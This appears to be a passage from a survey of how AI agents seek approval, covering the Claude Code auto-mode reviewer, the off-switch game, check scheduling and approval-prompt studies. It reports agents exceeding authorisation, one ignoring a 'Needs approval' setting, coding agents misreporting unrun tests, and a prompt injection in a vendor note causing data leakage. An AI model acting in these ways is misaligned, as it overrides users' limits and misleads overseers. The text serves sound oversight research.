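Suppose there is a 90% chance that the supervisor lets the agent open the shared drive, and a 50% chance that they let it delete files if it can open the drive. The probability that they allow deletion is then 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. A permission can never be more probable than any permission it depends on, so if the system approves everything above 0.5, it never approves deletion while refusing access.

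The formula can underestimate the probability of approval when a permission has two parents. For example, running a script may require permission to read both the script and its data, and both of those may require access to the project. Suppose 80% of people grant access to the project, and all of them also grant the other permissions. The correct probability for running the script is 0.8. But PATH multiplies the parents' probabilities as if they were independent, so it can't give more than 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

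The real decisions in Cui and colleagues' test are answers to scenarios, collected by Wu and colleagues, so they are also stated approvals. The test counts "Always share" as yes and the other three answers as no. PATH learned from 150 participants and 500 imaginary ones that ChatGPT generated, then predicted the answers of 51 other participants. It used their age, trust in AI and similar characteristics, but none of their past decisions.

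| Method | AUC | F1 | Contradictory predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | 0.677 | 0.406 | None |
| C-HMCNN, an earlier network for hierarchies | 0.678 | 0.286 | None |
| A separate predictor for each permission | 0.550 | 0.360 | 11.3% |

AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random yes above a random no, so guessing scores 0.5. F1 combines precision and recall into a score with a maximum of 1. PATH achieved its consistency without losing accuracy, but its accuracy was low. If about a third of the test answers were yes, a rule that approved everything would have an F1 of about 0.5, which is higher than PATH's. PATH's AUC was 0.90 on simulated data, so it lost much of its advantage over guessing when predicting real people's answers.

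### The automatic reviewer in Claude Code

An automatic reviewer allows or blocks planned actions in the supervisor's place. Claude Code has one in its auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for several paid plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer caught more dangerous commands in testing than people did.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code handles an action:

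1. It applies any rule the user has written to allow, refuse or ask about that type of action.
2. It allows actions that only read information and most edits inside the project folder.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, a separate language model.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude looks for another way to do the task.

There are some exceptions. For instance, the reviewer checks changes to certain protected files even when a user's rule allows them.

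The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says the explanations could persuade the reviewer to approve something, and the results could include a malicious web page that influences it. Without the explanations and results, the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

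By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the project, changing live systems and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The user can authorise many of these, but a vague request isn't enough. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server. The reviewer would block this because the user may have meant only the local copies. By the same reasoning, asking an agent to free space on the shared drive doesn't authorise deleting 400 particular files.

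The reviewer works in two stages. The first quickly answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic measured how the second stage changes the results:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

Overeager actions are those that went beyond what the user authorised. The 17% is an unsafe approval rate, the share of actions that the reviewer approved but should have refused. It is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases. In most of the unsafe approvals Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it could treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

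Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer then blocks matching actions. But Claude Code doesn't store these limits as rules, and they can disappear when it shortens a long conversation. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw disappeared in the same way. A written rule against the action avoids this problem.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. If nobody is available to answer, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the task. Users can also look through recent refusals and approve one. These safeguards respond only to refusals, so a mistaken approval doesn't cause Claude Code to ask the user.

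### A fixed policy and one person's answer

Claude Code's reviewer applies the same basic instructions to everyone, though users can add trusted services, rules and exceptions. Suppose two supervisors each ask an agent to delete a log folder that has no backup. One has always refused such deletions, and the other has always approved them. Unless they have written different rules, the reviewer treats both requests alike. A system that had learned from their past decisions would probably refuse the first supervisor's request and approve the second's.

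The two approaches also define success differently, so the 15.2% and 17% error rates measure different things. Wu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's answer. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. A policy can be right to block an action that a hurried supervisor would approve, but a system predicting that supervisor's answer would have to approve the action to be counted as correct.

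A policy can also block an action the supervisor wants. Anthropic has a category of hard denials, including sending code or secrets to an outside service, that the reviewer is meant never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or do it themselves.

In practice, a policy needs some evidence of what the user wants. Anthropic tried a version of the reviewer that was given only the agent's actions. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

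*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that an AI reviewer is often the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users can't always control the reviewer. Users could instead write the policy themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies whether people without a software background can do this in plain language. On the shared drive, a supervisor might write "never permanently delete a colleague's files". No system then has to infer this rule from the supervisor's clicks, but the supervisor has to think of it beforehand.

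### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

A model trained on a supervisor's hasty answers learns to predict those answers. Suppose the supervisor of the shared drive would quickly approve 95 of 100 clean-ups, but only 70 of those 95 after reading the lists of files. A system that correctly predicted every quick answer would approve 25 clean-ups that the supervisor would refuse after reading the lists, and collecting more quick answers would not reduce that number.

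Participants in Wu and colleagues' study made mistakes of this kind. When they wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. No participant shared exactly the necessary data throughout the study. A system that learns from these answers scores well by repeating the mistakes.

One approach is to collect many quick judgements and a few careful ones, then train a model to predict the careful ones. The research organisation Ought tried this with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in the 2010s. In the presentation *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans connected the project to agents that choose the action a supervisor would approve of most after slow judgement.

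*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) describes two tasks. In one, people estimated whether statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" were true, without looking anything up. They gave a probability after 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes to give a final answer. In the other, they judged politicians' claims, had longer time limits, and could search the web.

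The researchers then hid most of the slow answers from the training data and tried to predict people's final probabilities. They measured the average squared error. For example, predicting 0.5 when someone's final answer was 0.9 has a squared error of 0.16.

| Method | Error on political claims | Error on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best method, with all slow answers in the training data | 0.123 | 0.098 |
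| Best method, with about 3% of the slow answers | 0.127 | 0.112 |

Removing nearly all the slow answers made the predictions only modestly worse, which is encouraging for anyone who can collect only a few. However, even the best predictions of political judgements were not much better than always predicting 50%.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test of the idea. People's quick and slow answers were too similar, and differences between people were hard to separate from noise. The dataset also had fewer than 2,500 questions of each type, too few for the models of the time to learn which ones people find difficult. Today's language models know much more about the subject matter, which should help with the last problem. Solving the first two would still require different tasks and more answers from each person.

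A developer could record the supervisor's quick answers to 1,000 proposed deletions on the shared drive, then have the supervisor review the full file lists for 50 of them. If the supervisor often changed a yes to a no when a folder had a colleague's name on it, the model could learn to correct other quick approvals in the same way. The 50 cases would need to include enough of these reversals for the model to learn from, so they could not all be easy deletions.

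*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that when people give feedback on a language model immediately after an interaction, they may overemphasise surface qualities and miss consequences that appear only later. For the shared drive, this suggests asking the supervisor again after a few weeks, when colleagues have had time to notice missing folders. A model trained on those later answers would predict something closer to the supervisor's actual preference.

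## Deciding when to stop and ask

An agent that predicts its supervisor's answers can act on the predictions it is confident about and ask about the rest. But a confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. An agent that is 90% sure can rename a file, but it should be much surer before deleting the payroll records. Under decision theory, the agent should ask when it expects the answer to improve the outcome enough to justify interrupting the supervisor.

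### The value of an answer

Suppose a planned clean-up is worth +10 if it is good and −50 if it destroys something a colleague needs. The agent puts the chance that it is good at 0.9. Acting without asking is worth

> 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

Now suppose the agent asks first. The supervisor approves every good clean-up and refuses a bad one with probability *q*. A refused clean-up is worth 0, so asking is worth

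> 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − *q*) × (−50) = 4 + 5*q*

The answer therefore adds 5*q*. If the interruption subtracts 1, asking is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 0.2. A supervisor who catches one bad clean-up in ten adds 0.5, so the agent does better to go ahead without asking.

Small changes to the example can move that threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | What the answer adds | *q* needed if asking costs 1 |
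|---|---|---|
| None | 5*q* | Above 0.2 |
| The supervisor also refuses one good clean-up in ten | 5*q* − 0.9 | Above 0.38 |
| Backups reduce the loss from 50 to 10 | *q* | Asking never pays |
| The chance of a bad clean-up falls to 1% | 0.5*q* | Asking never pays |
| The chance falls to 1%, but the loss is 5,000 | 50*q* − 40.1 | Above 0.82 |

In the last row, acting without asking is worth −40.1, so an agent that doesn't ask does best to leave the files where they are. A supervisor who misses half of the bad clean-ups would make things worse by approving this one. When the stakes are higher, the agent needs a more reliable supervisor and also needs to ask more often.

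Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, extend the calculation to any question with a fixed set of answers. Let *V* be the expected value of the best action given what the agent believes. Then:

> net value of a question = Σ P(answer) · *V*(beliefs after that answer) − *V*(beliefs now) − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. A language model supplies the probabilities, partly by simulating the user's replies. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including confidence thresholds, in 18 of 20 conditions. But the tests required someone to assign a value to a correct diagnosis and a penalty to asking a question. Nobody has worked out a penalty, such as 50, for a bad deletion on the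 shared drive.

Asking is less valuable when mistakes are easy to fix, as the row about backups shows. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an agent that weighs asking first against acting and letting the user correct the result. On one test it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained specifically for the task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked.

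The downside of asking a question also varies. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes questions more heavily when their answers are unlikely to be useful, because simply counting questions would mean treating all interruptions alike. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person. If an agent searches for a missing detail itself, that person stays free to help with the other tasks.

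### The off-switch game

The same calculation can show when an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain of *U*, the action's value to them. Switching off has a value of 0.

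The main result is that if the human allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0, the robot never loses by waiting. If it thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. Its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

> min { expected gain from good actions, expected loss avoided on bad actions }

For the clean-up, these amounts are 9 and 5, so waiting adds 5. That matches 5*q* for a supervisor who catches everything.

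The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the human's judgement. A robot that is certain of *U* can't learn anything by waiting, so it does better not to wait if the human might decide wrongly. The human's choice also has to depend on *U*, because if the switch were triggered at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then allow for human error. Their "noisily rational" human allows the action with probability

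> 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 10, this person would approve 73% of good clean-ups and under 1% of bad ones. Asking would be worth about 6.5, well above the 4 for acting alone. With *β* = 50, they would approve 55% of good clean-ups and 27% of bad ones. Asking would be worth only 3.6, so the robot should bypass them. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

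This formula assumes that supervisors make the most serious mistakes least often, which overestimates how reliable real supervisors are. The supervisor of the shared drive hadn't read the list and would have missed a more valuable folder just as easily. The probability *q* describes this kind of error better, and researchers can measure it by mixing bad actions in with good ones.

A designer could make a robot defer more by making it less certain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

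The game also assumes that waiting has no downside. If an interruption loses 1 point and the agent sees only a 1% chance of losing 50 by acting, waiting saves at most 0.5 points on average, so the agent has a reason to go ahead. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), asking does lower the payoff, and the human can't override an agent that chooses to act without asking, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

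### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an agent may do better by sometimes not asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

Their main example happens to be about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent has deletion code that suits only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

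| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can't tell which code they are approving. They refuse on version 1.0 because the average result is −1, and approve on version 2.0 because it is +2. The policy is worth 1 overall.

The agent does better if it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. Running the old code is worth +1 on average. The person knows this policy, so they can infer from any question that the code is new, and they approve it only on version 2.0. Asking about the new code is worth 2.5 on average, so the whole policy is worth 1.75. This policy makes the agent's questions informative, but the person no longer oversees the old code.

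The agent could also include the code's version in its question. The person would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the agent could ask every time. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies.

Partial improvements in what the person can see or what the agent can communicate can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the best policy is to ask about only one of the two types of code, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The researchers also construct games in which giving the agent one extra message to send changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

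These results apply to an agent and a person who want exactly the same thing and coordinate perfectly, so an agent that asks less doesn't necessarily have bad intentions. But a developer who wants reliable oversight may have to accept a lower payoff.

### Where to put checks in a long task

On a task with many steps, an agent can ask for approval after every step, only at the end, or at some points in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Most followed the same cycle of confirming whether the result looked right, diagnosing the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, correcting the faulty step and having the agent redo everything after it.

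The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for expected time. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Let *T*\*(*k*) be the shortest expected time needed to finish from step *k*. The expected time is then:

> time to confirm step *j* + P(no error) · *T*\*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at step *m*) · [time to diagnose, correct and redo + *T*\*(*m* − 1)]

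The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. A program works backwards from the last step, which always has a check, and finds the best place for the next check from each earlier position. More frequent checks take more time but leave fewer steps to search and redo after an error.

The formula assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, that one error spoils all later steps, and that a person who checks a faulty result always notices. The last assumption is optimistic, since the first eight participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of their 40 trials.

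Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end.

| | Check at the end | Checks placed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 264.7 seconds | 228.9 seconds (13.54% less) |
| Participants who preferred it | 15% | 81% |

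Most of the time saving came from tasks with an error near the start, where intermediate checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks saved about 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Every task in the comparison contained an error, so the 13.54% saving doesn't apply to runs without one, where intermediate checks only add time.

The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than one that placed the same number of checks at random.

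Timing also matters when the agent needs information from its supervisor. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed details from task descriptions and supplied them at set points during the work. In one group of tasks, agents missing part of the goal solved 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. Supplying the missing detail a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but by 70% of the way through it no longer helped. When the models could choose whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

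### How the interval grows as agents improve

Zhou and colleagues designed their model for agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks. The agents of late 2026 are much more reliable, but the researchers also calculated how the schedule of checks changes with reliability on a 16-step image-editing task. If the agent gets each step right 70% of the time or less, the model schedules a check after nearly every step. At 99%, the model schedules only one check, at the end.

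A simplified version of the model shows what happens beyond that. In the image-editing simulation, confirming takes 10 seconds, diagnosing takes 3 seconds per step and redoing takes 10 seconds per step. With a check every *k* steps, confirming costs 10/*k* seconds per step. An error falls on average about halfway between two checks, so it costs about 13(*k* + 1)/2 seconds to find and redo. If the agent makes an error on a fraction *e* of steps, the total time per step is roughly

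> 10/*k* + *e* · 13(*k* + 1)/2

which is smallest when *k* is about √(1.54/*e*).

| Errors per step | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 4 steps |
| 1% | About 12 steps |
| 0.1% | About 39 steps |
| 0.01% | About 124 steps |

The interval between checks is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors needs a tenth as many checks. Longer tasks can offset this reduction. An agent with a 0.1% error rate needs only a final check on a 16-step task, but over 400 steps it has a 33% chance of making at least one error, and the formula gives about ten checks.

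These intervals apply only when the agent can redo the work it got wrong. For an irreversible deletion, the agent should decide whether to ask based on the value of asking about that particular action. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of deleting the wrong folder, the supervisor catches half of such mistakes and a check takes 10 seconds. Asking saves time on average if the folder would take more than 10 / (0.001 × 0.5) = 20,000 seconds to replace, or about five and a half hours. Even a very reliable agent should therefore ask before permanently deleting a week's work. Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

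### Asking a mentor to avoid irreversible mistakes

All these calculations use the agent's own estimate of the risk. If the clean-up has a 10% chance of being bad but the agent estimates 1%, it expects an answer to add at most 0.5, so it doesn't ask. An agent could instead ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar, even if it is confident.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can provably avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, by asking for help. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's score is its probability of finishing the run without a catastrophe. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

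The paper's first result is that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions, and enough wrong guesses make a catastrophe nearly certain.

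The second result is a guarantee that, under certain conditions, the agent's total chance of catastrophe gets as close as desired to the mentor's over a long enough run, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor falls towards zero. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's action, partly by asking at random moments. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none.

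The guarantee requires that:

- the mentor is always available and follows a fixed policy;
- an action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones;
- the agent can reliably measure how similar two situations are;
- the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

On the shared drive, the agent could stop asking about temporary files after a few answers and still ask when it first came across a folder of interview recordings. The second condition would fail if two folders looked alike to the agent but only one had a backup. The agent would then apply the answer about the backed-up folder to the other one and destroy the only copy of its files.

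The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can become just as careless. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes purpose if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it.

An agent may need to do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe. If it faces two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, it can't learn which is which by trial without risking the failure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that with a mentor and similar conditions, an agent's average reward per step can also approach the mentor's, even when its actions permanently change its surroundings.

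The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and it may have to keep asking questions for a very long time. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps where the agent asks shrinks in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)) over *T* steps. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 3% after a million steps when *n* is 1, but still 53% when *n* is 10. They suggest starting the agent with recorded examples so it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

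## What the supervisor is shown

When an agent asks for approval, the action hasn't happened yet, so the supervisor can only judge a description of it. The approval therefore covers what the description conveyed. A supervisor who clicks yes to "Delete 400 files?" hasn't agreed to lose interview recordings, even if they are among the 400.

Designers have to decide how much work one approval covers, whether the supervisor can do more than say yes or no, and where the description of the planned action comes from.

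### One step, a whole plan or a category

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the usual ways for a person to oversee an agent that operates a computer. Two of them ask for approval in advance: a preview of the whole plan, and a confirmation before a single step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. A plan for the shared drive might be "find old files, check for duplicates, delete". The supervisor could object to this approach and ask the agent to archive the files instead. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in one of its steps. In the shared drive example, the agent may not have chosen the files yet when the supervisor approves the plan.

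*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of approval with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could check and change each step, some could do both, and some could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by current standards.

Each kind of involvement caught errors that the other missed:

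| Correct results | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip: good plan, but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Currency: the plan merged two transactions, so the agent made only one | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |

Even so, most people failed to fix either problem. Three of the six plans had flaws, but only 3% to 21% of the participants who couldn't edit them said they didn't trust the plan, depending on the task and group. Editing could also spoil a good plan. The agent succeeded 95% of the time when it set alarms from its own correct plan, but only 75% of the time after people had been free to edit that plan. This matters more as agents improve, because a larger share of the plans people edit will already be correct.

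Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, a study of 48 people supervising agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people weren't correspondingly better at stopping the problematic actions they could see.

A supervisor can also approve a whole category of consequences at once. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The group with rules let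 through about 60% of the overreaching actions, while the group that decided case by case let through about 40%.

The rules themselves rarely let overreaching actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, 133 ran because someone approved them at the prompt. The two designs differed in several ways, so the study can't show why the second group approved more. But a label such as "send information" only identifies a type of consequence, and the supervisor still has to work out whether a particular message goes beyond the task.

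### More than yes or no

A supervisor who can only accept or refuse cannot answer "delete these, but keep the recordings". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents: a plain confirmation, and one that returns control to the person, who can change the action's parameters or add context before it runs.

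People use such options when they have them. Participants in He and colleagues' study could let a step proceed, comment on it or specify the action themselves. They specified 445 actions, but made only 91 comments before a step ran. Some supervisors become involved even earlier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with developers, describes "co-planning", in which a developer drafts the plan with the agent or gives it a partial solution to start from.

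The options also have to mean what users think they mean. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that in mid-2026 the Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude still created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no setting that guaranteed that Claude would ask first.

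### The agent's account and the record

An agent's account of its own work may be incomplete or wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs from more than 5,000 real sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

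A short report has to leave most things out, so omissions aren't necessarily a fault. More seriously, when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the agent's actions. Some reports also included results that the log didn't support. One stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files, not run them.

These reports describe finished work, but a supervisor may rely on a similar account in the middle of a task. For example, the supervisor may need to know what the agent did in the first nine steps to decide whether to allow the tenth.

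A log is more reliable because the harness writes it automatically, but it is tedious to read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or give up on reading the reasoning and execution details that an agent displays. One felt that following these details too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user.

A better layout makes the record quicker to use. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about what a coding agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They took an average of 44.0 seconds with a redesigned visual record and 99.7 seconds with the coding tool's ordinary output.

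A supervisor can also watch the agent work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on web pages with manipulative designs, such as terms hidden far down the page. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result.

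### A file that looks harmless

Sometimes an accurate description of the next step isn't enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

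The file contains the data that the user said must not leave, but the request looks fine because the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. On a shared drive, for example, an agent might move a colleague's current work into a folder called "temp" and later ask to empty that folder. Seen alone, the request would look like routine tidying.

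The researchers compared four approval interfaces:

- The conventional prompt gives a short description of the action.
- The action-grounded prompt adds the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log adds the user's original instructions and everything the agent has done so far, in order.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL) contains the same facts as the log but organises them around the action's consequence.

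For the invoices, the CCL shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. It doesn't mark this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction to send only totals. The log also includes the step in which the agent selected the raw rows, but the reviewer has to find that step and see why it matters.

Eighty volunteers recruited through social media took part, 20 for each interface. Each person decided on 12 requests, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests violated the user's instructions.

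| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Action-grounded prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

### Information and organisation

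The unsafe approval rate fell by 30.8 percentage points from the conventional prompt to the CCL. Most of that drop, 22.5 points, came from giving people more information, before any reorganising. The size of the information effect is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. A rough calculation puts it between 10 and 35 points, but this range is too narrow because the calculation treats every decision as independent.

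The log and the CCL contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising the evidence. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the CCL. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. Their 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so organising the evidence may have made no difference to unsafe approvals.

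The interval for comprehension also includes zero. The evidence that the CCL saves time is somewhat better. The estimated saving is 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

The CCL didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the CCL. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram of where the file came from might work better.

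People also refused more legitimate requests when they had more information. This would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are much rarer than in the experiment. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the study. Replacing the conventional prompt with the CCL would then stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding.

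Time aside, the change is worthwhile if an unsafe action is more than about 19 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal. That is plausible for leaking invoices or deleting a colleague's only copy of a folder, but not for deleting temporary files. In practice the rates would probably change, because people who rarely see violations tend to stop looking for them.

These decisions had no effect on anyone's files, so the study measured stated approval. The volunteers were unpaid and may have been more or less careful than someone supervising an agent at work.

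### Four principles for an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues based the CCL on four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The prompt quotes the original restriction, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it.
2. Bind the approval to the exact action. The prompt shows the tool, file and recipient from the system's own record instead of the agent's paraphrase, and the system checks again if any of them changes after the review.
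3. Compose the consequence. One statement combines the action with the earlier steps that matter.
4. Keep every claim checkable. The statement links to the events that support it, and the prompt shows where evidence is missing.

Before deleting files from a shared drive, an agent could quote the supervisor's request to delete "old files nobody needs", list the 400 files it plans to delete, and point out that colleagues edited 12 of them this week, with a link to each. The supervisor could check those 12 in a minute or two, which is more realistic than expecting them to read all 400 names.

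The third principle requires a system that can work out the consequence. The CCL relies on a monitor that records what the agent does and traces which files it used to make each new file. Participants in the experiment always saw correct statements, so the researchers tested the monitor separately. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. Removing the links between files reduced its detection rate for cumulative violations from 86.2% to 60.0%.

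A reviewer is unlikely to notice a consequence that the monitor has missed, especially if a reassuring statement discourages them from opening the log. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to test whether reviewers catch them.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with one agent, blocking reduced runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. The researchers suggest leaving clear violations to the monitor and sending a person the cases where evidence is missing, with an explanation of what is missing.

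### Checking and persuasion

An explanation can help someone check an agent's work or simply persuade them that it is right. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely too much on AI unless the explanations also made the AI's answers easier to verify. A green tick beside "price confirmed" gives the supervisor a reason to stop looking, while a link to the page with the price lets them check it in seconds.

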